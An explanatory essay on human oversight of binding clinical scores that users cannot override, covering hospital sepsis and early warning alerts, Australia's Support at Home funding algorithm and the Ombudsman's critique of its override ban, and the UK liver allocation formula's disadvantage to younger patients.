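# Human oversight of algorithmic clinical scores that users cannot override

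## What a clinical score is and how users lose the power to overrule it

A clinical score is a number or category that a fixed rule or a trained model computes from a patient's data, used to guide or decide care. Hospitals use scores to spot patients who are getting worse. Governments use them to set how much home help an older or disabled person gets, and transplant services use them to rank people waiting for an organ. Many scores are advisory, meaning the user may depart from them, but others are binding, meaning the result takes effect and the nurse, doctor or assessor using the score may not replace it.

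Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at the UC Davis hospital in Sacramento, received an alert that a patient had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. She was sure the alert was wrong because she thought the algorithm did not account for the patient's leukaemia. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, she said she needed a doctor's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong. She therefore drew blood for the test, at some cost and some risk of infection to the patient. The test came back negative, though that alone does not show that testing was unreasonable. The hospital disputes her account of the rules. It told the Journal that the protocol is a recommendation, and that it disciplines nurses for overriding an algorithm only when they blatantly breach standards of care.

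### From measurements to an action

Every score of this kind consists of inputs, weights or rules that turn the inputs into an output, a threshold, and an action that follows when the output reaches the threshold.

Early warning scores, which hospital staff use to identify deteriorating patients, clearly show the parts of a clinical score. Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015), in *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, studied a paper chart on a surgical ward in Oxford. Staff recorded heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, blood pressure and blood oxygen, gave each a weight, and added up the weights. A total of 4, or a single weight of 3, counted as an alert. According to *Development and validation of early warning score systems for COVID‐19 patients*, the better-known National Early Warning Score (NEWS) gives 2 points to a patient on supplementary oxygen and none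 to a patient breathing room air, and has recommended thresholds of 5 and 7. An alert may lead to more frequent measurement or a visit from a senior clinician, according to *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting*. A trained model differs mainly in that a computer fits its weights to past patients' records, often in combinations that nobody could add up by hand.

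An invented score for home help adds up the points for the answers to four questions. A person who scores 8 or more gets 14 hours of help a week, and anyone who scores lower gets 5. Mrs A has fallen twice this year but tells the assessor about only one fall.

| Question | Points | Mrs A's true answers | Mrs A as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing | alone 0, with help 2, unable 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Walking indoors | alone 0, with help 2, unable 4 | 2 | 2 |
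| Memory | no trouble 0, some 1, severe 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Falls this year | none 0, one 1, two or more 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | | 8 | 6 |
| Weekly help | | 14 hours | 5 hours |

She loses nine hours a week because of one wrong answer. The same error would not affect a neighbour whose true total is 12, because 10 still meets the threshold. Small errors matter most for people whose totals are close to the threshold, because there a small error can cause a large change in hours.

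Errors of this sort are common in practice. On the Oxford ward, Clifton and colleagues found a wrong weight, a wrong sum or both in 16.9% of 13,079 complete sets of observations. Staff got 3% of sets wrong within a run of zero scores, but 55% wrong in the first set after such a run ended, when the patient was starting to become unstable and a mistake could do most harm. Software that does the adding would remove most of these errors, but it would not supply facts that nobody entered. In *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?*, Nystrom (2020) points out that automated tools work mostly from the electronic record, which has missing data and misclassifications. Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy researcher at Berkeley, says in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that clinicians see how patients answer questions and how they walk, information the record often lacks.

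### Measuring whether a score is any good

Three statistical terms recur in arguments about scores. Sensitivity is the share of people with a problem whom the score flags. Specificity is the share of people without the problem whom it leaves alone. The Oxford figures give a worked case, if one treats the staff's recorded scores as the test and the correctly added totals as the truth. Of 1,554 sets that should have raised an alert, staff recorded an alerting score for 1,039, a sensitivity of 67%. Of the 15,241 that should not have, staff left 15,007 without one, a specificity of 98.5%. (The "truth" here is the chart's own rule. Whether the patients went on to become ill is another matter.)

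A lower alert threshold would miss fewer patients but interrupt staff more often. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* reports that the usual NEWS-2 threshold of 5 missed about 15% of episodes in one acute respiratory unit. Yet the score can already generate more than 35 alerts per 100 patient-days in a typical acute hospital.

A score that states a probability is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the event occurs. Among 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, about 20 have the event. A score can rank patients in the right order and still be badly calibrated. If it doubles everyone's risk, a threshold set at 20% will include patients whose actual risk is only 10%.

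All three are averages over groups. To override the alert, Beebe has to judge whether it is mistaken about this patient, and the averages don't show that.

### Five places where a person can act

People can intervene in the data entered, the result, the action taken on it, an appeal, or the rule itself.

An assessor with power over the data can correct a wrong answer. If Mrs A's assessor learns of the other fall, she can correct the entry, which raises the total to 8 and the award to 14 hours without overruling the system. Correction doesn't help if every answer is right and the total is 6, but the husband who lifts Mrs A out of bed each morning has just gone into hospital. No question on the form covers him, so the assessor needs power over the result to change 5 hours to 14. Replacing the system's result with one's own decision is an override, and it is the only one of the five powers that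 a ban on overrides removes.

Political argument tends to confuse the power to decide what data goes into a score with the power to overrule the result. HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026) reports that when an independent MP complained that clinicians could not override Australia's home-care algorithm, the minister replied that it relies on what assessors document. The reply addressed the algorithm's data, but not whether clinicians can change its result.

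Users who cannot override a score may also be tempted to change it by adjusting the data they enter until the total matches their own judgment. The Oxford study hints at something similar, although it used a paper score and did not establish whether staff mis-scored on purpose. When staff had wrongly recorded a total below the alert threshold, the next set of observations correctly raised no alert 73% of the time, compared with 46% when they had correctly scored an alert. Clifton and colleagues conclude that staff were sensing improvement and deterioration before the score reflected it. The chart had a place to record "clinician concern", but this added no points to the score. Part of the pattern may arise because patients just over the threshold are both easier to mis-score and more likely to drop back below it by the next round. The raw proportions cannot separate this effect from staff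 judgment.

Clinicians can sometimes depart from the treatment a score calls for without changing the score. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, was told by his charge nurse to give intravenous fluids to a woman whom the hospital's system had flagged for sepsis. He saw a dialysis catheter, feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs, and refused. A doctor who overheard ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding volume, and nobody changed the flag. Scientific American tells the story from Hart's side, and the hospital would not comment on the case. Departing from a score is much harder when it determines funding or hours of care, because Mrs A's assessor cannot provide nine hours of help that no one has funded.

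Appeals are left mainly to the patient or the family. To argue that a result is wrong, they need to know how it was reached, but in the Australian scheme they often do not know the reasoning behind the scoring, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. Appeals also take time, during which the person lives with the result.

Of all the powers over a score, the power to change the scoring rule affects the most people, and those who hold it work furthest from the patients. In October 2024 Missouri's health department changed the algorithm that determines who qualifies for state-supported home care, with the stated aim of directing services to people with greater needs. KBIA's *Missourians with disabilities and seniors could lose at-home care* (2024) quoted a department spokesperson as saying that nearly 8,000 people could lose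 that care over the following year. Jennifer Gundy, who runs a centre that supports 370 people at home, expected 18% of them to drop out, most of them still in need, and said she had been raising the concern with the state for about two years. These figures are forecasts rather than counts of people harmed, but they illustrate how one edit to a rule can change more results than an assessor could override in a career.

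A user who cannot override a score may still be able, on paper, to correct the data, decide what action to take, appeal, or seek a change to the rule. In practice, the data may already be correct, the action may depend on funding, the appeal may come without reasons, and someone else may control the rule.

### How the power over the result disappears

Sometimes the law prevents users from overruling a score. In Australia's home-care scheme, officials must set funding levels by methods prescribed in the rules, according to an email released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026). The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that assessors have no authority to replace the result, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

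Software can do the same without a statute, by displaying a result that users cannot change. In a survey by the union National Nurses United, 40% of nurses in facilities where automated systems predict outcomes, complications or discharge needs said they could not modify those scores to reflect their own judgement. For automated pain scores and wound assessments, the figure was 29% (Advisory Board, 2024). The union campaigns on this issue, and the figures are self-reports from nurses whose workplaces use such tools, so they are weak evidence about hospitals in general. Nurses who cannot edit a score may also still be free not to act on it.

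In organ allocation, a formula ranks everyone on a waiting list together. A doctor has no separate result to change for her own patient, and moving that patient up would move another down. Other scores are secret, including some that estimate a patient's risk of opioid misuse. The prescriber sees the number but cannot see its inputs or edit it. She may still be free to prescribe, but she cannot find out whether the number rests on a mistake, so she has little basis for disputing it.

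Some clinicians told the Journal that hospital administrators press them to defer to algorithms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists, among its conditions for real oversight, that overseers know they may override and that doing so will not hurt their careers when they have throughput targets to meet. An override button does not meet these conditions if staff have never heard of it or if their supervisor counts each use against them.

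The remedy depends on what stops users from overriding the score. Adding an override button does nothing where the law forbids its use, and nurses who expect a reprimand for overriding a score would get little help from a change in the law.

### Why binding and advisory scores are hard to tell apart

Beebe describes the alert as close to binding, while the hospital that employs her describes it as advisory. Both could be honest if the hospital is describing its written policy and Beebe is describing how the ward works. In an earlier National Nurses United survey of 1,042 nurses, 24% said that AI had prompted them towards choices they believed were against patients' interests. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 17% of that group could override the algorithm, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor to do so.

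Protocols are much of the reason users lose the power to overrule a score. In Hart's emergency department, a protocol turned the flag into an order to give fluids. NEWS-2 guidance, by contrast, advises nurses to use their own judgement about whom to see first, partly because many patients have a raised score even in their usual state.

Habit can also keep users from overruling a score. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated result over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) reviews research in which this bias appears even when a person keeps formal authority. Nystrom separates tools that sharpen a clinician's perception, as a microscope does, from tools that take over part of the work and leave the clinician to monitor the output. A clinician in that monitoring role can have full formal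 authority to disagree but seldom use it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to disregard or override the output. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes them, adding a person who cannot in fact overturn the output does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

Even so, users should not necessarily have the last word, because they can make false overrides, which replace a right result with a wrong one. For example, an assessor might warm to one client and grant 14 hours where 5 was correct, making a less engaging client wait longer. Australia's health department defends standardisation on related grounds, as a way to share limited funding consistently and equitably. A binding score prevents both false and correct overrides, and evidence is needed to determine which would have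 been more common. The remaining questions for each kind of score are what judgement a person can still exercise and whether it protects patients.

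## Home-care funding in Australia, where the law fixes the result

Support at Home is an Australian government programme that pays for nursing, personal care, cleaning and similar help for older people living in their own homes. Since it began on 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set how much funding each newly assessed person gets. The algorithm uses data from the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire filled in by the assessor who interviews the person. Neither the assessor nor the official who makes the formal decision may replace the algorithm's result.

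The IAT resulted from a royal commission on aged care, which recommended in February 2021 that the government replace its separate home-care programmes and merge its two assessment services. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days, according to *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a page from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO).

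### From the interview to a place in the queue

According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) User Guide*, the assessor records why the person wants help, what support they already have, their health and functioning, and anything else relevant to their care, and then draws up a support plan. Non-clinical assessors carry out home support assessments, and clinical assessors the more demanding comprehensive ones. The department's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026) explains that assessors can enter answers in an online portal or an app, or write them on paper and type them up later.

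During the interview the assessor uses one or more of 11 validated instruments, which are standard tests and questionnaires that researchers have checked to see whether they measure what they should. The version assessors trialled in 2023 included a mobility index, a depression scale for older people, two incontinence scales and a cognitive assessment for Indigenous Australians. Under 3% of people in that trial completed the depression scale or either incontinence scale, probably because the rest did not meet the criteria for using them.

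Written notes have much less influence than these tests. At a Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what assessors were for if they could not override the tool and it ignored their qualitative input, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The legal criteria for funding support his premise, because they refer only to scores. An assessor's note that a man is afraid to use his own stairs can affect his funding only if it leads someone to change a scored answer.

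EconoTimes reports that one algorithm then assigns a funding class and, for Support at Home, a separate one assigns a priority category. An official called an assessment delegate issues that class as a formal decision. The assessor still prepares the support plan and the delegate still approves particular services, within the limits the result sets.

Under the Rules, a funding class brings no money until the government allocates the person a place, so the priority category largely determines how long the person waits. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* describes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite substantial needs. On 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

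The department says it is not aware of any AI in the assessments. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* treats this reply as an evasion. The classification algorithm does apply fixed rules, most of which are public.

### The scoring rule

Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, as published in September 2025 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025), sorts people by two scores and a yes-or-no test. The functional independence score runs from 0 to 48, with higher scores for people who manage better alone. The needs met score runs from 0 to 36, with higher scores for people whose existing help covers more of their needs. The test is whether the person has "significant compounding factors", complications that make them harder to care for than others with similar scores.

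The Rules take the compounding factors from the person's scores on six groups of questions: cognition, medical conditions and medicines; social life; bladder and bowels; the carer; psychological state; and physical health and frailty. The table below rearranges the legal criteria. CHSP is the Commonwealth Home Support Program, which provides lighter help, and the numbers 1 to 8 are the Support at Home classes.

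| Functional independence | Needs met | Class without significant compounding factors | Class with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42–48 | 0–36 | CHSP | CHSP |
| 35–41 | 31–36 | CHSP | CHSP |
| 35–41 | 0–30 | CHSP | 1 |
| 30–34 | 30–36 | 1 | 2 |
| 30–34 | 0–29 | 2 | 3 |
| 25–29 | 28–36 | 3 | 4 |
| 25–29 | 0–27 | 4 | 5 |
| 0–24 | 29–36 | 5 | 6 |
| 0–24 | 23–28 | 6 | 7 |
| 0–24 | 0–22 | 7 | 8 |

A hypothetical Mr B has a functional independence score of 25, a needs met score of 25 and no significant compounding factors. This puts him in class 4, which had an annual budget of A$29,696 when the programme began, according to *Support at Home classifications 1-8*, a page by the care provider Trilogy Care. If the algorithm rated his compounding factors as significant, he would move to class 5 and get A$39,697. If the assessor had instead scored his functional independence at 24, one point lower on the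 48-point scale, he would be in class 6 and get A$48,114, which is A$18,418 a year more than in class 4.

If Mr B's wife, who cooks for him and helps him wash, went into hospital and his needs met score fell from 25 to 15, his class would not change, because every score from 0 to 27 counts the same for someone at his level of independence. The IAT includes a set of questions about carers, whereas the invented form that Mrs A's assessor used had none. For Mr B, though, the answers can raise his funding only if they change his compounding factors to "significant", and then by one class. If he had scored 24 for independence, his wife's absence would have moved him from class 6 to class 7.

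A common complaint about the tool is that it underestimates the needs of people with dementia. The table shows that the compounding factors, which include cognition, together add at most one class, however severe they are. They add nothing for someone who scores 42 or more for functional independence. Whether this places people with dementia in too low a class depends on how well the functional questions capture the effects of memory loss, which the table cannot show.

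The word "significant" is hard for an outsider to check. In an October 2025 email included in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), an official explained that the Rules set out the first two layers but omit the regression equations behind the third. A regression equation weights each factor by how closely it tracked some outcome in past data. Without the weights, Mr B's family could work out from the Rules that he belongs in class 4 or class 5, which differ by A$10,001 a year, but they could not find out which one.

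The official also wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm, since it was "not a black box model". A year later the Commonwealth Ombudsman said the IAT would remain a "technological black box" unless the department disclosed more. Both descriptions can be right, because a regression is easy to inspect with its equations, but outsiders did not have them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this, but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a person's result.

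Even the full equations would not show what the weights are based on. The best way to build such a tool is to assess many people, record the care they then receive, and see which amounts of care produce good outcomes at each level of need. Hindustan Times reports that no public evidence shows anyone did this for the IAT, and that experts instead estimated people's support needs from their answers. If so, the algorithm reproduces, at best, the average judgement of those experts. That is a reasonable starting point when outcome data doesn't exist, but it gives no strong reason to prefer the formula to the judgement of an expert who has met the person.

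### How assessors lost the override

The department ran a three-month live trial of the IAT from April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It hired Taylor Fry, an actuarial consultancy, to judge whether the data was good enough to build a classification system on. Taylor Fry checked the data for completeness, validity, reliability and bias, but did not review the model that the department would build from it. It understood that the department would test the model substantially before using it, and that the results would inform how far a person kept final responsibility for funding. It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without using it to set funding.

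Taylor Fry said the scope of its review did not include whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker, and it urged the department not to rely on its opinions alone. It also found that very few people took the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department wrote to assessors about the tests' importance. The trial therefore had little early data on cognitive impairment, which critics say the algorithm undervalues.

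According to evidence at the Senate hearing that Pocock attended, the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, handed down in May 2024. The timing weakens a later argument by the department, which has said that more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25 informed changes to the classification algorithm. That financial year began in July 2024, so the government had decided to make the result binding before any of those assessments took place.

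Assessors got the detailed instructions on the eve of the launch. The department planned to release version 8.1 of its assessment manual on 31 October 2025, and its officials prepared to telephone assessment organisations the same day. The manual allowed assessors to override the IAT result only to recommend certain other kinds of care:

- restorative care, a short programme to help someone regain independence;
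- end-of-life care at home;
- transition care after a hospital stay;
- residential care, whether permanent or respite.

For ongoing home support, assessors had to accept the class that the system produced. The manual gave moving a person from class 3 to class 4 as an example of what not to do. In their talking points, officials called the rule a clarification but also said the permitted circumstances were "now limited", which suggests that assessors had more latitude before. The prepared answers ruled out an exception for First Nations people and advised assessors to use culturally appropriate tests instead. Another question was whether the calculation would allow for hardship or other extenuating circumstances. The prepared answer described the three layers of the scoring rule but did not mention hardship.

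If an assessment was in progress at the changeover on 1 November 2025, the assessor had to start it again in the new IAT. This included finished comprehensive assessments that were only waiting for a delegate's decision, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026).

The override function stayed in the software because assessors needed it for the four permitted kinds of care. The software prompted assessors who used it to give a reason. The department planned to monitor its use from 1 November and to raise any misuse with the assessor's employer through contract management, though it promised a supportive and educational approach at first. The instructions do not describe the software as blocking forbidden overrides. The law made the result binding, but whether an assessor was allowed to use the override depended on the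 kind of care they meant to recommend. This could easily lead to mode confusion, in which a user is wrong about what state a system is in or what that state does.

The data could still be corrected. If someone found an error in an assessment, the delegate had to request a correction within 42 days of the decision. A person who disagreed with a class had 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department in writing to reconsider it.

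### The government's case

The main argument for a binding result is equal treatment. The department argues that two people with the same abilities, help at home and complications should get the same money, and that they will not if one of them meets a more generous assessor. The best support for this argument would be a measurement of how much classes varied among people with the same needs when assessors had discretion, but the department's talking points do not include one. Still, some variation is very likely when thousands of people make such judgements, and the people it disadvantages rarely find out.

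The department also denies that it has removed clinical judgement. It argues that assessors choose which tests to use, draw out what reticent people leave unsaid, and decide how to score what they see, so the formula only adds up what a skilled person has found. The Mr B example supports this argument in part. The assessor's judgement matters a great deal, because a single point can be worth A$18,418, but the assessor has to judge each answer separately and cannot consider whether the total makes sense.

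Another argument against overrides is that funding is limited. A place in class 8 costs about seven times as much as one in class 1, so a generous override for one person could lengthen the wait for others. Recent spending weakens this argument. According to HeadTopics, the MP Rebekha Sharkie told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, and she cited industry figures that providers had room for another 30,000 people. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, blamed the underspending on providers who lacked capacity, and noted that the aged care budget had roughly doubled to A$44 billion since 2022. If Sharkie is right, money was available and generous assessments did not cause the queue. But if providers lacked capacity, as Rae said, placing people in higher classes would have funded some hours of care that nobody could deliver.

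Officials also relied on legal advice. They told assessment organisations that the wording of section 81-10 did not allow anyone to recommend or approve an ongoing class other than the IAT result. This reading of the Rules looks correct, but using it to defend the policy is circular because the government makes the Rules.

### What families and reviews report

Individual accounts suggest that the algorithm underestimates people's needs. A woman who started a Change.org petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, writes that her partner has a brain tumour and depends on physiotherapy to keep walking. Her partner was on level 3 of four under the old system, and after a reassessment the algorithm assigned class 3 of eight. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that the tool has rated people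 as needing less support than they were already getting. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) makes a similar case for people with motor neurone disease, who can lose function fast. Their class may be out of date within months, and a long wait for a place makes the mismatch worse.

Lynda Henderson, who helped design the assessment, described her "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. According to Aged Care Guide, Peter Willcocks, who sits on the government's aged care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that wrongly calculated welfare recipients' debts. Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter calling for the return of human oversight.

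This evidence shows that some results look badly wrong to people who know the case, but not how many. Even a perfectly accurate algorithm would produce a stream of complaints that it gave too little, because people who get less than they expected complain, while people who get more than they need have no reason to.

The numbers from formal reviews have the same weakness. About 800 people had asked for a review by April 2026. A later count in Aged Care Guide, from some time between the opening of the Ombudsman's investigation that month and his report in October, gives these outcomes:

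| Outcome | Number | Share of all 541 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer affirmed the decision | 92 | 17% |
| Reviewer varied the decision or set it aside | 132 | 24% |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Reviewers changed the result in 132 (59%) of the 224 cases they decided on the merits. Those changes are a tiny share of the 200,000 or more assessments that assessors complete in a year, but neither percentage is an error rate. The 59% covers only people who thought their result was wrong, knew how to challenge it and did not give up. Using the share of all assessments as an error rate would treat everyone who never asked for a review as correctly classified, including those who were too ill, too tired or too poorly informed to try.

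The outcomes also don't separate different kinds of mistake. A reviewer may change a decision because the assessor entered a wrong answer, the person's health has since declined, or new documents have turned up, none of which is an error in the algorithm. An affirmed decision is also ambiguous, because section 81-10 fixes the class for a given set of scores. If reviewers have no more power than delegates to depart from the formula, "affirmed" may mean only that the arithmetic was right. In that case, Mr B's family could lose a review even if the reviewer agreed that class 4 was far too low. The 215 withdrawals are the largest group and the least informative, since they may include people who got a new assessment, gave up or died.

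### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who handles complaints about federal agencies, began investigating complaints about the tool in April 2026. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that critics objected because he was not examining the tool itself. Clare Sullivan, who heads MND Australia, warned that the inquiry might therefore miss the central issue. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) reported that the human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed the investigation and stressed human oversight, transparency and accessible review.

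On 26 October 2026, Anderson published a 104-page report with ten recommendations. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He also concluded that a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair and consistent, according to Orange City Life. That second finding directly challenges the government's case, which rests on consistency.

One of Anderson's reasons was that the department did not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created, and might still not understand them. Another was that the department's public account made its trials and consultations appear to cover the current tool, when they had covered earlier versions under earlier legislation. The department had held no meaningful consultation on the current model, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays these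 criticisms from a report in The Guardian. This helps to reconcile the department's claim that it ran 22,000 live trials with evidence at a Senate estimates hearing, reported by Aged Care Guide, that nobody trialled the algorithm before the rollout. The 2023 trial tested the IAT's questions but could not have tested the binding formula, which the department had not yet built.

The findings on quality control may matter most in practice. The department did not ensure that assessment organisations met the quality requirements in their contracts or verify that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. It also made too little use of complaints to detect faults. Yet its defence of the binding result depends on skilled assessors supplying good data. The formula treats equal scores equally, but if one assessor scores Mr B at 25 and a less qualified one scores him at 24, the formula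 turns that one-point difference into a gap of two classes.

Anderson found that the department had complied with neither of two recommendations from the royal commission into Robodebt. One was that people should have a clear way to seek review of automated decisions and an explanation in plain language, and that the business rules and algorithms should be public. The other was that a body should monitor and audit automated decisions. The department knew about at least part of this before the launch. The October 2025 email about the regression equations was a response to the third point of a "Rec 17.1", which matches the Robodebt recommendation on publishing algorithms, but the equations stayed unpublished for the programme's first eleven months.

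The comparison with Robodebt is limited because the government used Robodebt to demand money that people did not owe, whereas the IAT applies criteria prescribed by law. But both schemes used a calculation that the people affected could not check, and no independent body watched for errors in either.

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, so the critics in April were right about its scope. Orange City Life describes many of the outcomes as inappropriate, but "many" is not based on a measured rate. Anderson based his case for change on the law, the lack of transparency and the poor controls, and he called for an independent clinical evaluation to fill this gap.

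His central recommendation was that Parliament let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The assessor meets the person, but a delegate makes the formal decision from the record, so a second person would review the case before any override. The department "noted" the recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. Mark Butler, the health minister, and Rae conceded that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right" and promised to consider the report carefully.

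### Exceptions, a bill and a further review

The government has so far kept the override ban but offered ways around it, including a function for editing an assessment after it is completed. An expert quoted in The Medical Republic called this function a workaround that creates inefficiencies and avoids the deeper questions about the tool. It lets assessors change the data but not override the result, so if the answers are already accurate, assessors can use it to change a person's class only by entering less accurate ones.

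In July 2026 the government announced an escalation route that lets assessors refer a result they think is wrong to the department. This is an exception, meaning that someone other than the user grants a departure in a single case. Anderson doubted that it was enough. Each referral takes time that an ill person may not have. The department also needs a legal basis for changing a result, and as long as section 81-10 fixes the class for a given set of scores, it seems unable to do more than correct the scores.

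On 16 October 2026, ten days before Anderson's report appeared, the government announced a stronger form of review for certain decisions. This is apparently the exceptional-circumstances review that it expects to start in January 2027. Its effect will depend on what counts as exceptional. His wife's stay in hospital is a disaster for Mr B, but it might not qualify, because such stays are common among people in their eighties.

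Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on health and aged care, has proposed a more direct change in a private member's bill, the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026. The bill would let assessors vary a result that is inaccurate in their clinical judgement. It would also require notices to explain how the tool was used, and give everyone assessed since November 2025 the right to seek reassessment (HelloCare, June 2026). A campaigner claims in the Change.org petition that the Senate has passed the bill and that the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

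In November 2026, a Senate committee's interim report on Support at Home also recommended changing the law immediately to allow a human override at the point of assessment, one of its 19 recommendations. According to HeadTopics, senators argued that the two algorithms frequently underestimate people's needs. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the committee found that flawed scoring causes severe delays in care. The delays surely have more than one cause. A low class reduces what a person gets, but the wait for a place also depends on the priority category, how many places the government releases and whether providers have staff.

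The committee and Ruston's bill would give the override to the assessor who conducts the interview, while the Ombudsman would give it to the delegate. The assessor knows more about the case, but a persuasive family can lobby the assessor in person. A delegate can more easily compare cases and keep decisions consistent, but might overrule the formula based only on paperwork. None of the proposals includes an estimate of how often people would use the override, or how many of those uses would be false overrides.

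The government has also announced an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms, and promised to publish the report and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027. To settle the dispute over accuracy, the reviewers would need to have several qualified assessors examine the same people without seeing the algorithm's result. They could compare how much the assessors differed from one another with how much they differed from the formula. The government's case would look strong if the assessors disagreed by two classes and the formula's result fell in the middle, but not if the assessors agreed and the formula gave a lower class.

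## Organ allocation, where a formula ranks the patients

A donated liver survives only for hours outside the body, and many people on the waiting list could use it. The doctors who know those people best are badly placed to choose between them, because each doctor owes loyalty to her own patients and has never met most of the others. If the doctors argued it out, patients whose doctors argue well would have an advantage. Transplant services therefore agree on a formula in advance and use it to rank the whole list.

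In home care, a higher funding class for Mr B costs money and may lengthen a queue, but moving a transplant patient up the list takes a particular liver away from another patient, who may die before the next one arrives. This makes the case for a binding score stronger, and some critics of predictive scoring accept part of it. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that health services need some principled way to share out organs, and that human judgement cannot compare thousands of potential recipients in the time available. Before the UK adopted its present formula, its regional system already used one, ranking patients by the severity of their disease with a score called UKELD that doctors calculate from a few blood tests.

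### How the UK liver score works

In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, began offering livers nationally by a new formula, the Transplant Benefit Score. The aim, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, was to gain more years of life from each liver and reduce deaths on the waiting list. The score uses 7 facts about the donor and 21 about the recipient, and the calculation has four steps:

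1. Predict how long the patient would live without a transplant, counting only the next five years. This is the patient's "need".
2. Predict how long the patient would live with this particular liver, again counting only five years. This is the "utility".
3. Subtract need from utility.
4. Rank the patients by the result and offer the liver to the one at the top. If that patient's team declines, offer it to the next.

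Each prediction is a curve, S(t), which gives the chance that the patient is still alive at time t. The area under the curve up to five years is the expected time alive in that period, so the score is the area between two curves:

Score = ∫₀⁵ S_with(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S_without(t) dt

Both areas stop at five years, so the formula does not count any year of life after that. To illustrate the effect with simple arithmetic, suppose there are two patients and we know exactly how long each would live.

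| | Ms C, aged 30 | Mr D, aged 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 4 | 1 |
| Years of life with one | 34 | 13 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 30 | 12 |
| Years counted without a transplant | 4 | 1 |
| Years counted with one | 5 | 5 |
| Score | 1 | 4 |

Mr D gets the liver, although Ms C would gain 18 more years from it than he would. This ranking is defensible because, without a transplant, Mr D will be dead in a year and Ms C has four, so both can live if a second liver arrives in the meantime. But people like Mr D keep joining the list, so Ms C may reach the top only when she is dangerously ill, after waiting for most of those four years.

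A patient group warned of the problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It objected that the cap underestimated how much younger patients could gain and did not account for the effect of a long wait on careers and families. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the developers chose five years because they had only five years of follow-up data.

### Why younger patients wait longer

The cap explains only part of young patients' disadvantage. If Ms C became ill enough to have one year left, her score would rise to 4, the same as Mr D's. A cap on its own removes the advantage young patients would have if all their future years counted, but it does not put them behind older patients who are equally close to death. The rest of the disadvantage comes from the first step, which predicts survival without a transplant.

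Researchers modelled that prediction using synthetic data and the records of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh since 2002. They compared two age groups whose disease was equally severe by the older UKELD measure.

| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD severity score | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
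| Predicted days alive with one | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Predicted survival with a transplant is almost the same for both groups, because most recipients of any age survive for five years and the cap excludes any survival beyond that. The difference in scores comes almost entirely from the 598-day gap in predicted survival without a transplant. Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely with a UKELD below 49, the usual severity threshold for joining the waiting list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to score that high. The American and continental European formulas showed no such preference by age.

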